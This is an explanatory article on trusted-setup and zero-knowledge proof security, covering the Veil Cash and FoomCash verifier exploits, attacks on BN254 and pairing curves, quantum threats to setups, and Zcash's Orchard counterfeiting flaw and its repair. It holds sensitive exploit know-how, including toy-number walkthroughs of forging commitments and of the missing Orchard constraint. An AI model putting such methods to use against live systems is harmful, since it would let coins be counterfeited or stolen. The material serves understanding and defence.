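Ordinary tests could easily miss the mistake because honest proofs still passed. The Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but Rekt's *Default Settings* notes that the audit didn't cover the contract containing the verifier. zkSecurity admitted that it could have missed the same error, since clients often don't share their deployment code, and said it would now insist on seeing it. FoomCash had offered a bounty since June 2025 to anyone who could break its system, but for about eight months nobody claimed it by finding this mistake, which could be detected by comparing two published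 values.

### How much did the two services lose?

Around 20 February 2026, someone took all 2.9 ETH (about $5,000) from Veil Cash's 0.1 ETH pool in a single transaction. It made 29 withdrawals, each with an invented serial number instead of one from a real deposit. Decurity, a security firm, then removed 2.025 ETH from Veil Cash's other pools before anyone else could, and returned it. The unknown attacker also returned the 2.9 ETH later that day, so Veil Cash recovered everything. zkSecurity's summary lists the loss as 5 ETH, roughly the sum of the two amounts.

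A few days later, two parties used the same method on FoomCash. On Base, a zkSecurity team member known as duha_real took 99.97% of the tokens in ten withdrawals. On Ethereum, Decurity took 99.99% in thirty. Published estimates of the total differ by more than $800,000:

| Source | Base | Ethereum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkSecurity | No separate figure | No separate figure | $1.4 million in one place, $1.5 million in another |
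| QuillAudits | $316,000 | About $1.3 million | About $1.6 million |
| Rekt | About $320,000 | About $1.9 million (the remainder) | $2.26 million |

QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) and Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) nearly agree on the value of the tokens taken on Base but differ on those taken on Ethereum, probably because they used different prices. QuillAudits observed that the takers sold the Ethereum tokens for dollar-backed coins at an apparent discount, so a value based on the earlier market price would be higher. No single price is right when someone sells nearly all of a contract's supply of a token at once.

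The sources also disagree on what to call the event. QuillAudits calls it an attack and found that the proceeds were still in the takers' accounts when it wrote. zkSecurity calls it a rescue by friendly researchers. Rekt reports that the Base researcher kept about $320,000 under the terms of FoomCash's bounty, whose only rule was the code. By Rekt's figures, that left at most about $1.9 million, or 86%, to return to FoomCash.

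zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. At its request, the security company Dedaub searched many blockchains for verifiers with the same two values, and found none with significant money or recent activity. But zkSecurity also found the mistake in public code that other developers might copy, including a teaching version of Tornado Cash that 248 people had bookmarked.

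### What a user can check

Users of a setup have to rely on the participants, on the design, and on the developers who put the parameters into service. The two incidents failed at different points:

| Question | Sprout, 2016–2018 | Veil Cash and FoomCash | Can a user verify the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a participant honest? | Unknown, but honesty couldn't prevent this flaw | Phase 2 had no participants | Only for their own contribution |
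| Is the design sound? | No | Yes | Only by studying a security proof or trusting experts who have |
| Are the parameters in use the ceremony's output? | Yes | No, phase 2 never produced any | Yes, if the circuit and the full transcript are public |

Someone who verified every message in Sprout's transcript would have found nothing wrong, because the design specified the surplus elements. Experts can miss such design errors for years, and the errors can be in the circuit as well as the proof system. In *SoK: What Don't We Know?*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software and found that developers often leave out equations that a circuit needs. In 2019, one wrong operator in a code library left a value in Tornado Cash's circuit unchecked, which could have let an attacker empty the service.

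The parameters in use are the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can read gamma and delta from a public contract and see whether they are equal. This takes minutes and would have exposed the mistake in both services, but it catches only that mistake. It would not detect a developer who made the sole contribution and kept the secret.

To check the setup fully, a user compiles the circuit from its source code, combines it with the phase 1 string to get the starting point of phase 2, and verifies each contribution from there. The user then compares the resulting verification key with the one in the contract. This shows that the key came from the ceremony and who is supposed to have contributed.

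*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which proposes a Groth-based system for writers, treats corrupted key distribution as a separate risk from colluding participants. A tampered proving key could make a writer's proofs leak private data, even though the proofs would still be sound. The paper recommends publishing hashes of the transcript and building the expected verification key into the software, so that nobody can swap it later. But this also preserves a wrong key, as in FoomCash's contracts, where the fixed key was the placeholder.

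Correct parameters are also useless if the software doesn't check the proofs. In March 2026, the security researcher Alex Sol, working with AI, discovered that zcashd, one of Zcash's two main node programs, had not been checking Sprout proofs since July 2020. Normally it made two passes over each new block and checked the Sprout proofs only on the second. A shortcut borrowed from Bitcoin's software marked the block as fully checked after the first pass, so zcashd never checked the proofs. A dishonest miner could have used this to drain the Sprout pool.

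Zebra, an independently written node program that had been running since 2023, did check the proofs and would have rejected such a block. The developers could also establish afterwards that nobody had exploited the bug. The proofs are still on the blockchain, so Wilcox and colleagues invite anyone to confirm with a corrected program that they are all valid. This check can't show whether anyone forged coins before October 2018, because proofs forged with the surplus elements pass it.

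## What if the secret can be computed from public data?

A setup can fail even if its design is sound, its software works and every participant is honest. The published string contains g^tau, and only one exponent in the group's range produces that value, so the string determines the secret tau. Erasing the shares removes every copy of tau, but anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can compute it again from the string.

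Adding participants doesn't protect against this attack. A string with 141,416 contributions is no harder to break than one of the same length that a single person made on the same curve. A new ceremony on that curve would produce a new secret, but it would be no harder to compute. An attacker who computes tau once can forge proofs on an ordinary computer for as long as anyone accepts the string, and can sell tau to others.

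### How the published powers help an attacker

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in bits, where n bits means about 2ⁿ steps. In a group of p elements, trying every exponent takes p steps, but a faster method needs only about √p. To find the exponent of 16 in the small group used earlier (powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11), the attacker lists the first four powers, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Dividing 16 by 2⁴ gives 1, which is on the list as 2⁰, so the exponent is 4 + 0 = 4. BN254, the curve used by Tornado Cash and many other Ethereum applications, has a group of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so this method needs about 2¹²⁷ steps.

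A structured string gives the attacker more than g^tau. In 2006, Jung Hee Cheon showed how to use g^(tau^d) as well, provided that d divides p − 1. In the small group, p − 1 is 10, so d = 2 works. The string for tau = 4 is 2, 16, 9, and its third entry is 2^(tau²). The nonzero squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, so the attacker has only five exponents to try. Since 2⁵ is 9, tau² must be 5, which means tau is either 4 or 7. The second entry is 16, which equals 2⁴, so tau is 4.

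The attacker has split one search among ten numbers into a search among five and a search among two. In a large group, the first search covers (p − 1)/d numbers and the second covers d, and the list trick reduces each to its square root. The total is roughly √(p/d) + √d steps. In practice the first term is much larger, so the attack lowers the security level by half the bit length of d.

The condition on d is easy to meet. Designers choose curves for SNARKs so that p − 1 is divisible by a high power of two, because this speeds up the prover's work with polynomials. These are the approximate losses if the attacker uses the highest suitable power of two in each string:

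| Ceremony | Curve | d | Bits lost | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's KZG ceremony, shortest string | BLS12-381 | 2¹¹ | 5.5 | 122 |
| Ethereum's KZG ceremony, longest string | BLS12-381 | 2¹⁴ | 7 | 120 |
| First Powers of Tau | BLS12-381 | 2²¹ | 10.5 | 117 |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau, full length | BN254 | 2²⁸ | 14 | 113 |

A loss of 14 bits reduces the attack's work by a factor of about 16,000. But a million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would still need about 330 billion years to do 2¹¹³ steps. Cheon's attack is a reason not to publish more powers than an application needs, but it doesn't threaten these ceremonies by itself.

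### A second route through the pairing

In practice, the group's elements are points on an elliptic curve, and the best known attacks on well-chosen curves are the square-root methods above. A pairing allows another attack, because anyone can use it to compute e(g, g)^tau from g and g^tau. This value has the same exponent but lies in a finite field, where the attacker can break elements into factors.

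The small group shows why factors help an attacker, because its elements are ordinary numbers that can be factored, unlike points on a curve. Since 2⁵ is 9 modulo 23, and 9 is 3 · 3, twice the exponent that gives 3 must be 5 modulo 11. That exponent is 8, because 2 · 8 is 16, which is 5 modulo 11. To find the exponent that gives 18, the attacker writes 18 as 2 · 3 · 3 and adds the exponents 1 + 8 + 8 to get 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The result is correct, since 2⁶ is 18 modulo 23.

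Pairing curves compensate by using very large fields, whose elements take about 3,050 bits for BN254 and 4,570 for BLS12-381. Cryptographers designed BN254 to withstand attacks of 2¹²⁸ steps, but after Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster method of attacking such fields in 2016, most estimates fell to between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹¹⁰ steps. Todd and Bowe's disagreement over Sprout, which also used BN254, was about such estimates. Published estimates for BLS12-381 range from about 2¹¹⁷ to 2¹²⁶ steps.

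Most of the work in a field attack is finding the exponents of small factors. The attacker can reuse those results for other secrets on the same curve, so finding a second ceremony's secret would take much less work than finding the first.

### The warning about BN254

On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation advised people to treat BN254 as insecure. Halvorsen (2026) reported in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* that they told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the Foundation considered BN254 vulnerable to today's computers but Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. Wallets sign with secp256k1, a curve that has no usable pairing.

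The warning implies nothing about the people who contributed to Tornado Cash's setup. Its users have to leave because nobody can replace the parameters. In 2020, the developers gave up the power to change the contracts, which protected users from the developers but also made a repair impossible.

Vitalik Buterin put BN254's strength at about 78 bits, and perhaps 60. The imaginary million computers would need almost ten years for 2⁷⁸ steps but only 19 minutes for 2⁶⁰. These times are a rough guide, since the steps of different attacks take different amounts of work. Even the higher figure would mean somebody knows an attack at least four million times faster than the published ones.

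Nobody has published such an attack. In *Ethereum Foundation Warns Tornado Cash Users Over BN254 Risk*, Brooks (2026) reports that researchers dispute both the evidence and whether an attack would be practical. They include Charles Guillemet of the wallet maker Ledger and Ariel Gabizon, who discovered the flaw in Sprout's proof system.

The objection to the evidence is fair, but the advice can be sensible even if the evidence is weak. A user who withdraws needlessly pays a fee and gives up the convenience of the service, but staying could mean losing everything, because a forger would withdraw from the same pool and leave nothing for the last owners. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) puts the four main pools at about $444 million. Brooks counted more than 5,000 ETH (roughly $7 million) in withdrawals by the next day, less than 2% of that total.

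Buterin also called BLS12-381, which protects Ethereum's blobs and its validators' signatures, "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe", as quoted by Halvorsen. This is in tension with the Foundation's assurance that Ethereum itself was safe, although an attack that only a government could carry out is a different danger from one that a thief could. Buterin said that developers had reworked Ethereum's plans towards hash-based cryptography. They had not yet chosen a replacement for the validators' signatures or set a deadline, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026).

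### What did the AI companies disclose?

The BN254 warning came a day after Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

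Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies didn't say whether elliptic curves are affected and won't publish their methods. The US government was no more specific. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

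The rest is inference. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattices and hash functions, so the obvious candidates are the older methods, which rely on factoring or discrete logarithms. Baird reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, warned on 3 December that systems using RSA or elliptic curves could be in jeopardy. A better attack on finite fields would fit the Foundation's advice particularly well, because it could break pairing curves without affecting wallets. But this is weak evidence, because so little is public. Buterin cited unverified "whisper networks", and nine Bitcoin developers said the same day as Prince's warning that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. No public evidence shows that Drake and Sanso had seen the companies' findings, or that those findings concern BN254.

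AI could plausibly find such an attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with one of the company's models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

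The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that if an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code for anyone to try. A speed-up that leaves an attack too slow to run is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. If BN254 had 60 bits of security, someone could demonstrate the attack by running it, whereas a 78-bit attack would probably remain theoretical.

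An attacker could demonstrate the attack without revealing the method or endangering anyone's money. Sceptics could hash a sentence they choose to a point on BN254, so that nobody knows its exponent. If the attacker returned the exponent, anyone could check it instantly. Publishing tau from a real ceremony would be just as convincing, but it would let anyone forge proofs.

If the companies' findings include BN254, erasing secrets was never enough to prevent forgery on that curve. Anyone who had found the same method earlier could have used it to forge proofs under Sprout's or Tornado Cash's parameters, and those proofs would look valid today.

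### What could a quantum computer do to a setup?

A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, including Drake, estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 paper from Google Quantum AI, that for secp256k1 the computation would need fewer than half a million physical qubits and take 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the version. An earlier design needed about nine million qubits. No such machine existed when they wrote.

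An "on-setup" attack, in the paper's terms, is an attack on fixed public parameters. One quantum computation recovers tau from two elements of the string, and all later forgeries run on ordinary computers. The attacker could rent a quantum computer once, or buy tau from someone who had already recovered it.

The attacker has no deadline either. Someone stealing a Bitcoin payment in transit has to compute the owner's key before the network records the payment, which takes ten minutes on average. Some types of quantum computer, such as those built from trapped ions, are 100 to 1,000 times slower than the superconducting machines behind the 18-minute estimate, so they would need between a day and about two weeks. That is far too slow to steal the payment, but fast enough to attack a string that has been public for years.

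These estimates don't apply directly to pairing curves, for which Babbush and colleagues made no detailed calculation. They expect breaking BN254 to take only moderately more resources than breaking secp256k1. BLS12-381 would require a somewhat larger machine because its coordinates take 381 bits, but they still expect the first capable machines to break it. Switching to larger curves would not delay an attack for long. Breaking a 1,024-bit curve would require almost 5,000 error-corrected qubits instead of 1,200 to 1,450 and take about 64 times as long, but Babbush and colleagues think that the first machine to break a 256-bit curve might soon have a successor that could do it.

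The damage would depend on what the string protects:

- In Tornado Cash, an attacker could withdraw more than they had deposited, and nobody might notice until a pool ran dry.
- In Zcash's Sapling pool, they could create coins secretly, with the turnstile as the last limit on what they could take out.
- On Ethereum, they could convince validators that a blob's data was available when it wasn't. This could halt layer-2 networks, whose operators might then face a ransom demand. Babbush and colleagues put the value at risk at roughly 15 million ETH, although many of these networks have administrators who could pause them.

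Babbush and colleagues faced the same problem as the AI companies, since publishing the attack would help attackers and withholding it would lead people to doubt their claim. They kept their quantum circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they have a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on secp256k1, which is the step of Shor's algorithm that requires the most computation. A program tested the circuit on 9,000 inputs derived from a hash of the circuit, so the researchers couldn't simply choose inputs that happened to work.

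The proof still requires some trust. Babbush and colleagues had to correct the first version because a software bug would have let someone forge it. They also compressed the proof with Groth's 2016 system, so anyone relying on the proof has to assume that nobody knows the secret from that system's setup.

### Dropping the ceremony but keeping discrete logarithms

Some proof systems have no setup secret but still fail if someone can compute discrete logarithms. Many of them use Pedersen commitments, which need two group elements, g and h, such that nobody knows the exponent that turns g into h. Developers derive the elements by hashing public values, so nobody learns the exponent during setup. But the public elements determine it, so anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can find it.

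In the small group, let g = 2 and h = 3. Alice commits to 4 coins by picking a random number, 1, and publishing 2⁴ · 3¹, which is 2 modulo 23. If she discovers that 3 is 2⁸ modulo 23, she can write her commitment as a power of 2 with exponent 4 + 8 · 1 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. She can then claim that she committed to 9 coins with the random number 10, because 9 + 8 · 10 = 89 is also 1 modulo 11 and so gives the same commitment. She has gained five coins.

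Babbush and colleagues list two systems with this weakness: Mimblewimble, a design for private payments that Litecoin uses, and Bulletproofs, a proof system used in the cryptocurrency Monero. In both, the attacker again needs only one computation, since g and h are the same for everyone. Babbush and colleagues also say that Zcash's Orchard pool, which uses the ceremony-free Halo 2 system, eliminated on-setup attacks. That is hard to reconcile with listing Bulletproofs, because Halo 2's commitments also rely on fixed elements whose relative exponents must stay unknown.

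These systems still avoid two of the dangers described above. They publish no powers of a secret, so Cheon's attack has nothing to work with, and they don't need pairings, so they can use curves on which the finite-field attack is hopeless:

| Proof systems | Must someone erase a secret? | Must discrete logarithms be hard? | Does the finite-field attack matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth (2016), and PLONK, Marlin and Sonic with KZG-style commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
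| Bulletproofs and Halo 2 | No | Yes | No |
| STARKs and other hash-based systems | No | No | No |

### Proofs built from hash functions

In a hash-based system, the prover evaluates a polynomial at many points and hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains. This value, called a Merkle root, commits the prover to the whole list. The verifier asks for the values at random positions, and the prover reveals them together with the hashes that connect them to the root. Further random checks show that the values lie close to a polynomial of low degree. The only public parameters are the choice of hash function and settings, which contain no secret. These proofs are called STARKs, and Starknet, a layer-2 network, already uses them.

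The main disadvantage of hash-based proofs is their size. They usually take tens or hundreds of kilobytes, while one of Groth's proofs fits in a few hundred bytes. According to Babbush and colleagues, Litecoin's developers considered STARKs for private payments but rejected them because they required too many resources. *Ethereum’s Quantum-Safe Privacy Push Faces Scaling Costs* (Brooks, 2026) describes EIP-8288, a proposal that would save space on Ethereum by combining many signatures and proofs. Its remaining obstacles are the heavy computation needed to generate proofs, limited network capacity and disagreement over which scheme to use.

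Hash-based systems also rest on assumptions that can fail, including a secure hash function and, in many systems, unproved conjectures about how few random checks are enough to catch a cheat. Writing on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) warned that researchers had disproved some of these conjectures within a few months, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. New attacks could lower such figures again (CryptoSlate, *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*). The Foundation set a target of 128 bits that does not depend on any conjecture.

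A drop from 100 bits of security to 80 cuts the computation needed to forge a proof by a factor of about a million, which is as alarming as many of the figures for BN254. But developers can respond by requiring more random checks in each proof. Forging one proof also gives an attacker no secret that helps forge the next, whereas computing the secret behind a structured string gives the attacker a permanent backdoor.

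Security also depends on the choice of hash function. The Ethereum Foundation spent eight years on Poseidon, a hash function designed to need little computation inside circuits. In August 2026, Drake announced that Ethereum's main network would use SHA or BLAKE instead (*The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, 2026). Researchers had found partial attacks on weakened versions of Poseidon, though nobody had published a practical attack on the full version. Proving statements about SHA and BLAKE takes more computation, but cryptographers have studied them for longer.

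## What did Zcash gain by dropping the ceremony?

Since 31 May 2022, Zcash users have been able to hold hidden coins in a pool called Orchard. Its proofs involve no setup secret, so its users don't have to trust anyone who took part in a ceremony. But Orchard's circuit lacked a necessary constraint from the first day, and until June 2026 anyone who noticed could have forged coins.

### Committing to a polynomial without a secret

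Orchard uses Halo 2, which grew out of Halo, a proof system that Sean Bowe, Jack Grigg and Daira Hopwood published in 2019. A KZG commitment needs a row of elements that encode powers of tau. Halo instead uses unrelated elements, one for each coefficient of the polynomial. Developers derive these elements by hashing public labels, as they do for Pedersen commitments.

Suppose hashing has produced the elements 3 and 13 in the small group used earlier (powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11). To commit to f(X) = 4 + 3X, the prover computes 3⁴ · 13³, which is 6.

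Now the prover wants to show that f(2) = 10. There is no hidden point at which to test the claim, and revealing all the coefficients would make the proof as long as the polynomial. Halo uses an inner-product argument, named after the sum 4 · 1 + 3 · 2 = 10, in which each coefficient meets a power of 2. Each round of the argument halves the number of coefficients:

1. The prover pairs each coefficient with the other one's partner. This gives the elements 13⁴ = 18 and 3³ = 4, and the numbers 4 · 2 = 8 and 3 · 1 = 3. The prover sends all four.
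2. A hash of these messages produces a random challenge, say 2. Its inverse modulo 11 is 6.
3. The prover merges the coefficients into 4 + 2 · 3 = 10 and sends the result.
4. The verifier merges the two elements into 3 · 13⁶ = 18 and the two powers into 1 + 6 · 2 = 13, or 2.
5. The verifier checks that 18¹⁰ equals 6 · 4² · 18⁶ (both are 9) and that 10 · 2 equals 10 + 2 · 3 + 6 · 8 (both are 9 modulo 11).

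The prover has revealed one number instead of two. A polynomial with 2,048 coefficients takes 11 rounds. A cheat has to send the cross terms before learning the challenge, so in a large group a false claim almost never survives. (Real proofs also add randomness to hide the coefficients.)

### Postponing the slow step

Step 4 takes the most computation because the verifier has to combine every element in the row. For a circuit with a million rows, this requires about a million exponentiations. A verifier in Groth's 2016 system needs only a few pairings, however large the circuit is.

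Halo's main idea was to postpone this step. The merged element 18 is 3¹ · 13⁶, so it is a commitment to the polynomial 1 + 6X. The challenges determine that polynomial, and even a very long one of this kind is quick to evaluate at a point. A verifier can therefore provisionally accept a claimed merged element, combine it with the claims from other proofs using random weights, and do the slow calculation once for all of them. This technique, called accumulation, also allows recursion, in which each new proof verifies the previous one and carries the postponed work forward.

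Recursion needs a proof system that can efficiently describe its own verifier. oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* explains that Halo 2 uses two curves, Pallas and Vesta, for this. Each curve's group is the same size as the number system containing the other curve's coordinates, so a circuit on one curve can check a proof made on the other without conversions.

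Orchard launched without recursion, and Zcash's developers were still working on recursive proofs in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Zcash Developers Work on Response to Possible Cryptographic Risks* (2026). A node can already check many Orchard proofs together and do the slow step once for the whole batch.

The price is longer proofs. A Sapling payment with two inputs and two outputs needs four of Groth's proofs, at 192 bytes each. Orchard covers the same payment with one proof of 7,264 bytes:

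| | Sapling (Groth) | Orchard (Halo 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup secret that someone must erase | Yes | None |
| Proof data for two inputs and two outputs | 768 bytes | 7,264 bytes |
| Verifier's work | A few pairings per proof | Grows with the circuit, but many proofs can share most of it |
| Parameters for a corrected circuit | New phase 2 ceremony | Anyone can compute them |

The older pools, Sprout and Sapling, stayed open after Orchard launched and still relied on ceremony parameters. But Orchard eventually held nearly 88% of all shielded coins, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). Someone who knew Sapling's secret could still forge coins there and move them into Orchard, up to the limit set by Sapling's turnstile.

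### The constraint that was missing

In April 2026, Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group that Zooko Wilcox co-founded, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws in the protocol. On 29 May, the day after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8, Hornby used the model to review Orchard's circuit and found a way to counterfeit coins (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*).

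Zcash stores hidden money as notes, each of which has a value and an owner's address. To spend a note, the owner publishes its nullifier, a serial number that the network records so that nobody can spend the same note again. The nullifier depends on a private nullifier key. If an owner could spend the same note with different keys, each key would produce a new nullifier, and the network would treat them as spends of different notes.

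The circuit therefore has to check that the nullifier key belongs to the address. The nullifier key helps determine another number, the viewing key. The address contains a base element and the result of raising that base to the viewing key, an operation called multiplication on elliptic curves. A correct circuit accepts only the viewing key that produces this result from the base.

Suppose an address contains the base 3 and the result 13, and the true viewing key is 5, since 3⁵ is 13 modulo 23. A forger picks a false nullifier key, which leads to the viewing key 2. The check should fail, because 3² is 9, not 13. But Orchard's circuit did the calculation with a separate copy of the base, and nothing forced the copy to equal the original. The forger can enter 6 as the base, and 6² is 36, which is 13 modulo 23. The forger needs no secret knowledge to find the 6, because it is 13 raised to the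 power 6, and that exponent is the inverse of 2 modulo 11. In the real circuit, the unchecked copy entered only the middle stage of the calculation, which makes the algebra longer but no harder.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) traces the error to two lines of code, one for each coordinate of the base. Both lines used a function that enters a value into the circuit, instead of one that also requires the value to match another. A separate constraint already made the copies of the base at successive steps equal, so requiring the first copy to match the real base fixed them all.

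The error also made theft possible. An attacker who knew the contents of someone else's note, perhaps from a hacked wallet program, could have spent it without the spending key, even if the owner kept that key on a separate hardware device.

### Repaired in five days

Hornby wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it created unlimited counterfeit coins. He reported the flaw late on 29 May to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers led the repair. On 2 June, an emergency change made nodes reject every Orchard transaction. On 3 June, an upgrade reopened the pool with a corrected circuit, and the public learned of the flaw the next day.

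In 2018, the Zcash company took almost eight months to repair the flaw in Sprout's proof system, and it disclosed the flaw three months later. The 2026 repair could be quick partly because Halo 2 has no phase 2, so the developers could compute the corrected circuit's verification key from public elements instead of holding another ceremony, which had taken about three months for Sapling. PLONK with KZG commitments would have offered the same advantage and kept proofs short.

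### Why can't anyone tell whether it was used?

A forger only had to enter false private values into the circuit, and the zero-knowledge property hides those values. The extra nullifiers look like any others. The GitHub advisory mentions searching for suspicious patterns, such as many notes that are later combined, but ordinary private payments vary too much for such a search to establish whether forgery occurred.

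Rechecking Orchard's old proofs doesn't help either. When zcashd skipped its Sprout checks, developers could run the correct checks later because the proofs were still on the blockchain. Orchard's nodes checked every proof, but against a key for the wrong circuit. A forged proof passes that check, and nobody can test it against the corrected circuit without the private values.

Wilcox and his co-authors think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, because it had escaped expert cryptographers for years, Hornby was unusually well equipped to find it, and the repair left little time to exploit it after the discovery. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) reports that earlier reviews with older AI models had also missed it. That makes it less likely that an attacker found it with AI before 28 May, but it is little evidence against discovery by a patient human expert,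 who had four years and could read the same public code. The people who made the official estimates also have a strong interest in Zcash's reputation, though they told users not to rely on the estimates.

Zcash's price fell by more than 40% in two days after the disclosure. The particular difficulty comes from hiding transaction amounts, which Bitcoin doesn't do, although Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, blamed the fragility of blockchains in general.

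### Moving to a new pool

Zcash opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, on 28 July 2026, 60 days after Hornby's discovery. It uses the corrected Orchard circuit and Halo 2, with small changes. Ironwood has its own records of notes and nullifiers, so a forged Orchard note doesn't exist there (Zcash Protocol Developers, 2026). Coins can move from Orchard to Ironwood only through the turnstile, which counts them publicly. Orchard no longer accepts new deposits, and updated wallets send payments for old Orchard addresses to Ironwood.

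Owners have to move their coins themselves. About 40,000 moved on the first day. Galaxy reported that by 30 July, Ironwood held 410,000 to 413,000 coins and Orchard still held about 3.29 million, so roughly 11% had moved.

Some coins will never leave Orchard, because their owners have lost the keys. ZODL's developers say in *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* that this doesn't matter for the money supply, since the turnstile limits what can leave Orchard whether or not other owners move their coins. They are correct, but they promise less than Wilcox and his co-authors did in June, when they spoke of proving that Orchard contained no counterfeit coins. A reader on the Zcash forum objected that a forger could take counterfeit coins through the turnstile before honest owners moved theirs.

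The last owners to leave would then bear the loss. Moving costs little, so even an owner who thinks forgery very unlikely has a reason to move early.

### What the Lean proof covers

The developers also wanted evidence that Ironwood's circuit contained no similar mistake. Project Tachyon, a Zcash development project, led an effort to prove this with formal verification, in which a program such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof. On 7 July, Wilcox said the proof was nearly finished, and by the launch three weeks later the pool had been verified. Language models wrote much of the proof's detail under human guidance, which cut the work from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026).

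The proof covers the soundness of the proof system and the rules of the protocol around it. Sean Bowe described the result as removing every source of undetectable counterfeiting from Ironwood. That claim doesn't cover counterfeiting that people could detect. CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* explains that the team concentrated on the specification because people can find errors in node software later by replaying the blockchain. For this purpose, the circuit has to count as part of the specification, because Orchard's written rules were right but replaying the blockchain couldn't reveal that its circuit didn't enforce them.

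The programmer oxarbitrage modelled Orchard's cryptography in Lean and proved that Halo 2's step-by-step multiplication gives the same result as ordinary multiplication. The theorem is true, but it covers only calculations that start from the right base, and Orchard's circuit let the prover start from another one. People still have to check that a theorem describes the circuit in use, because Lean can confirm only that the theorem follows from its assumptions.

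That project also lists its assumptions, which include the sizes of the two curve groups, the security of several hash functions, and the reliability of the check that enforces equality between values in a circuit. Another team can prove some of these, and Project Tachyon's work went further on the proof system. But no one can yet prove that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so Ironwood's soundness still depends on that assumption.

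Ironwood's designers prepared for that assumption to fail. In new notes, a hash of the contents helps determine the randomness that hides them. If Zcash has to shut down its elliptic-curve system, owners could use this link to prove that their notes are genuine. Even an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms couldn't substitute other contents. The Zcash Protocol Developers stress that this doesn't protect payments against quantum computers today. A future upgrade would still have to add the recovery procedure.

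### Retire the ceremonies or keep the short proofs?

After dropping the ceremony, Zcash no longer had to assume that at least one participant was honest. It still risked errors in circuits and code, and one did occur. Developers of Groth-based systems have also left constraints out of their circuits, so dropping the ceremony did not create this type of error. But changing proof systems meant writing new code, and the flaw was in that code. A project that replaces a setup should take the risk of new flaws into account.

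Zcash's known counterfeiting flaws came from the design of a proof system, an incomplete circuit and a skipped check, and no participant is known to have betrayed a setup. This record is weak evidence that the ceremonies were safe, because researchers can find a missing constraint by reading public code, but the code would not show whether all the contributors to a ceremony had pooled their secrets.

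The best argument for retiring setups is that people can become more confident in a circuit by auditing it again with better tools, as Hornby did, or by proving it correct. They mostly can't become more confident in an old ceremony, because nobody can go back to 2018 and check whether a contributor's laptop was compromised. Ironwood also needs no pairing, so an attack like the one feared against BN254 wouldn't affect it.

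Short proofs are still valuable where users pay for every byte and every step of verification, as in an Ethereum contract. Zcash can use proofs nine times as long because its nodes were built to check them. For an application whose users pay for verification, a setup with several independent contributors may be less risky than a hurried switch to unfamiliar code.

The case for retiring Sapling has grown stronger. Basis Desk's *Zakura Proposes Faster Zcash Sapling Deprecation* (2026) reports that Zakura, which develops Zcash node software, has proposed stopping deposits into the pool. In late November, Sapling held about 400,000 coins, worth roughly $295 million, but fewer than 2.6% of the previous month's transactions used it. Miners, who can switch to Ironwood, accounted for about two thirds of that activity. The proposed NU7 upgrade would also disable Sprout.

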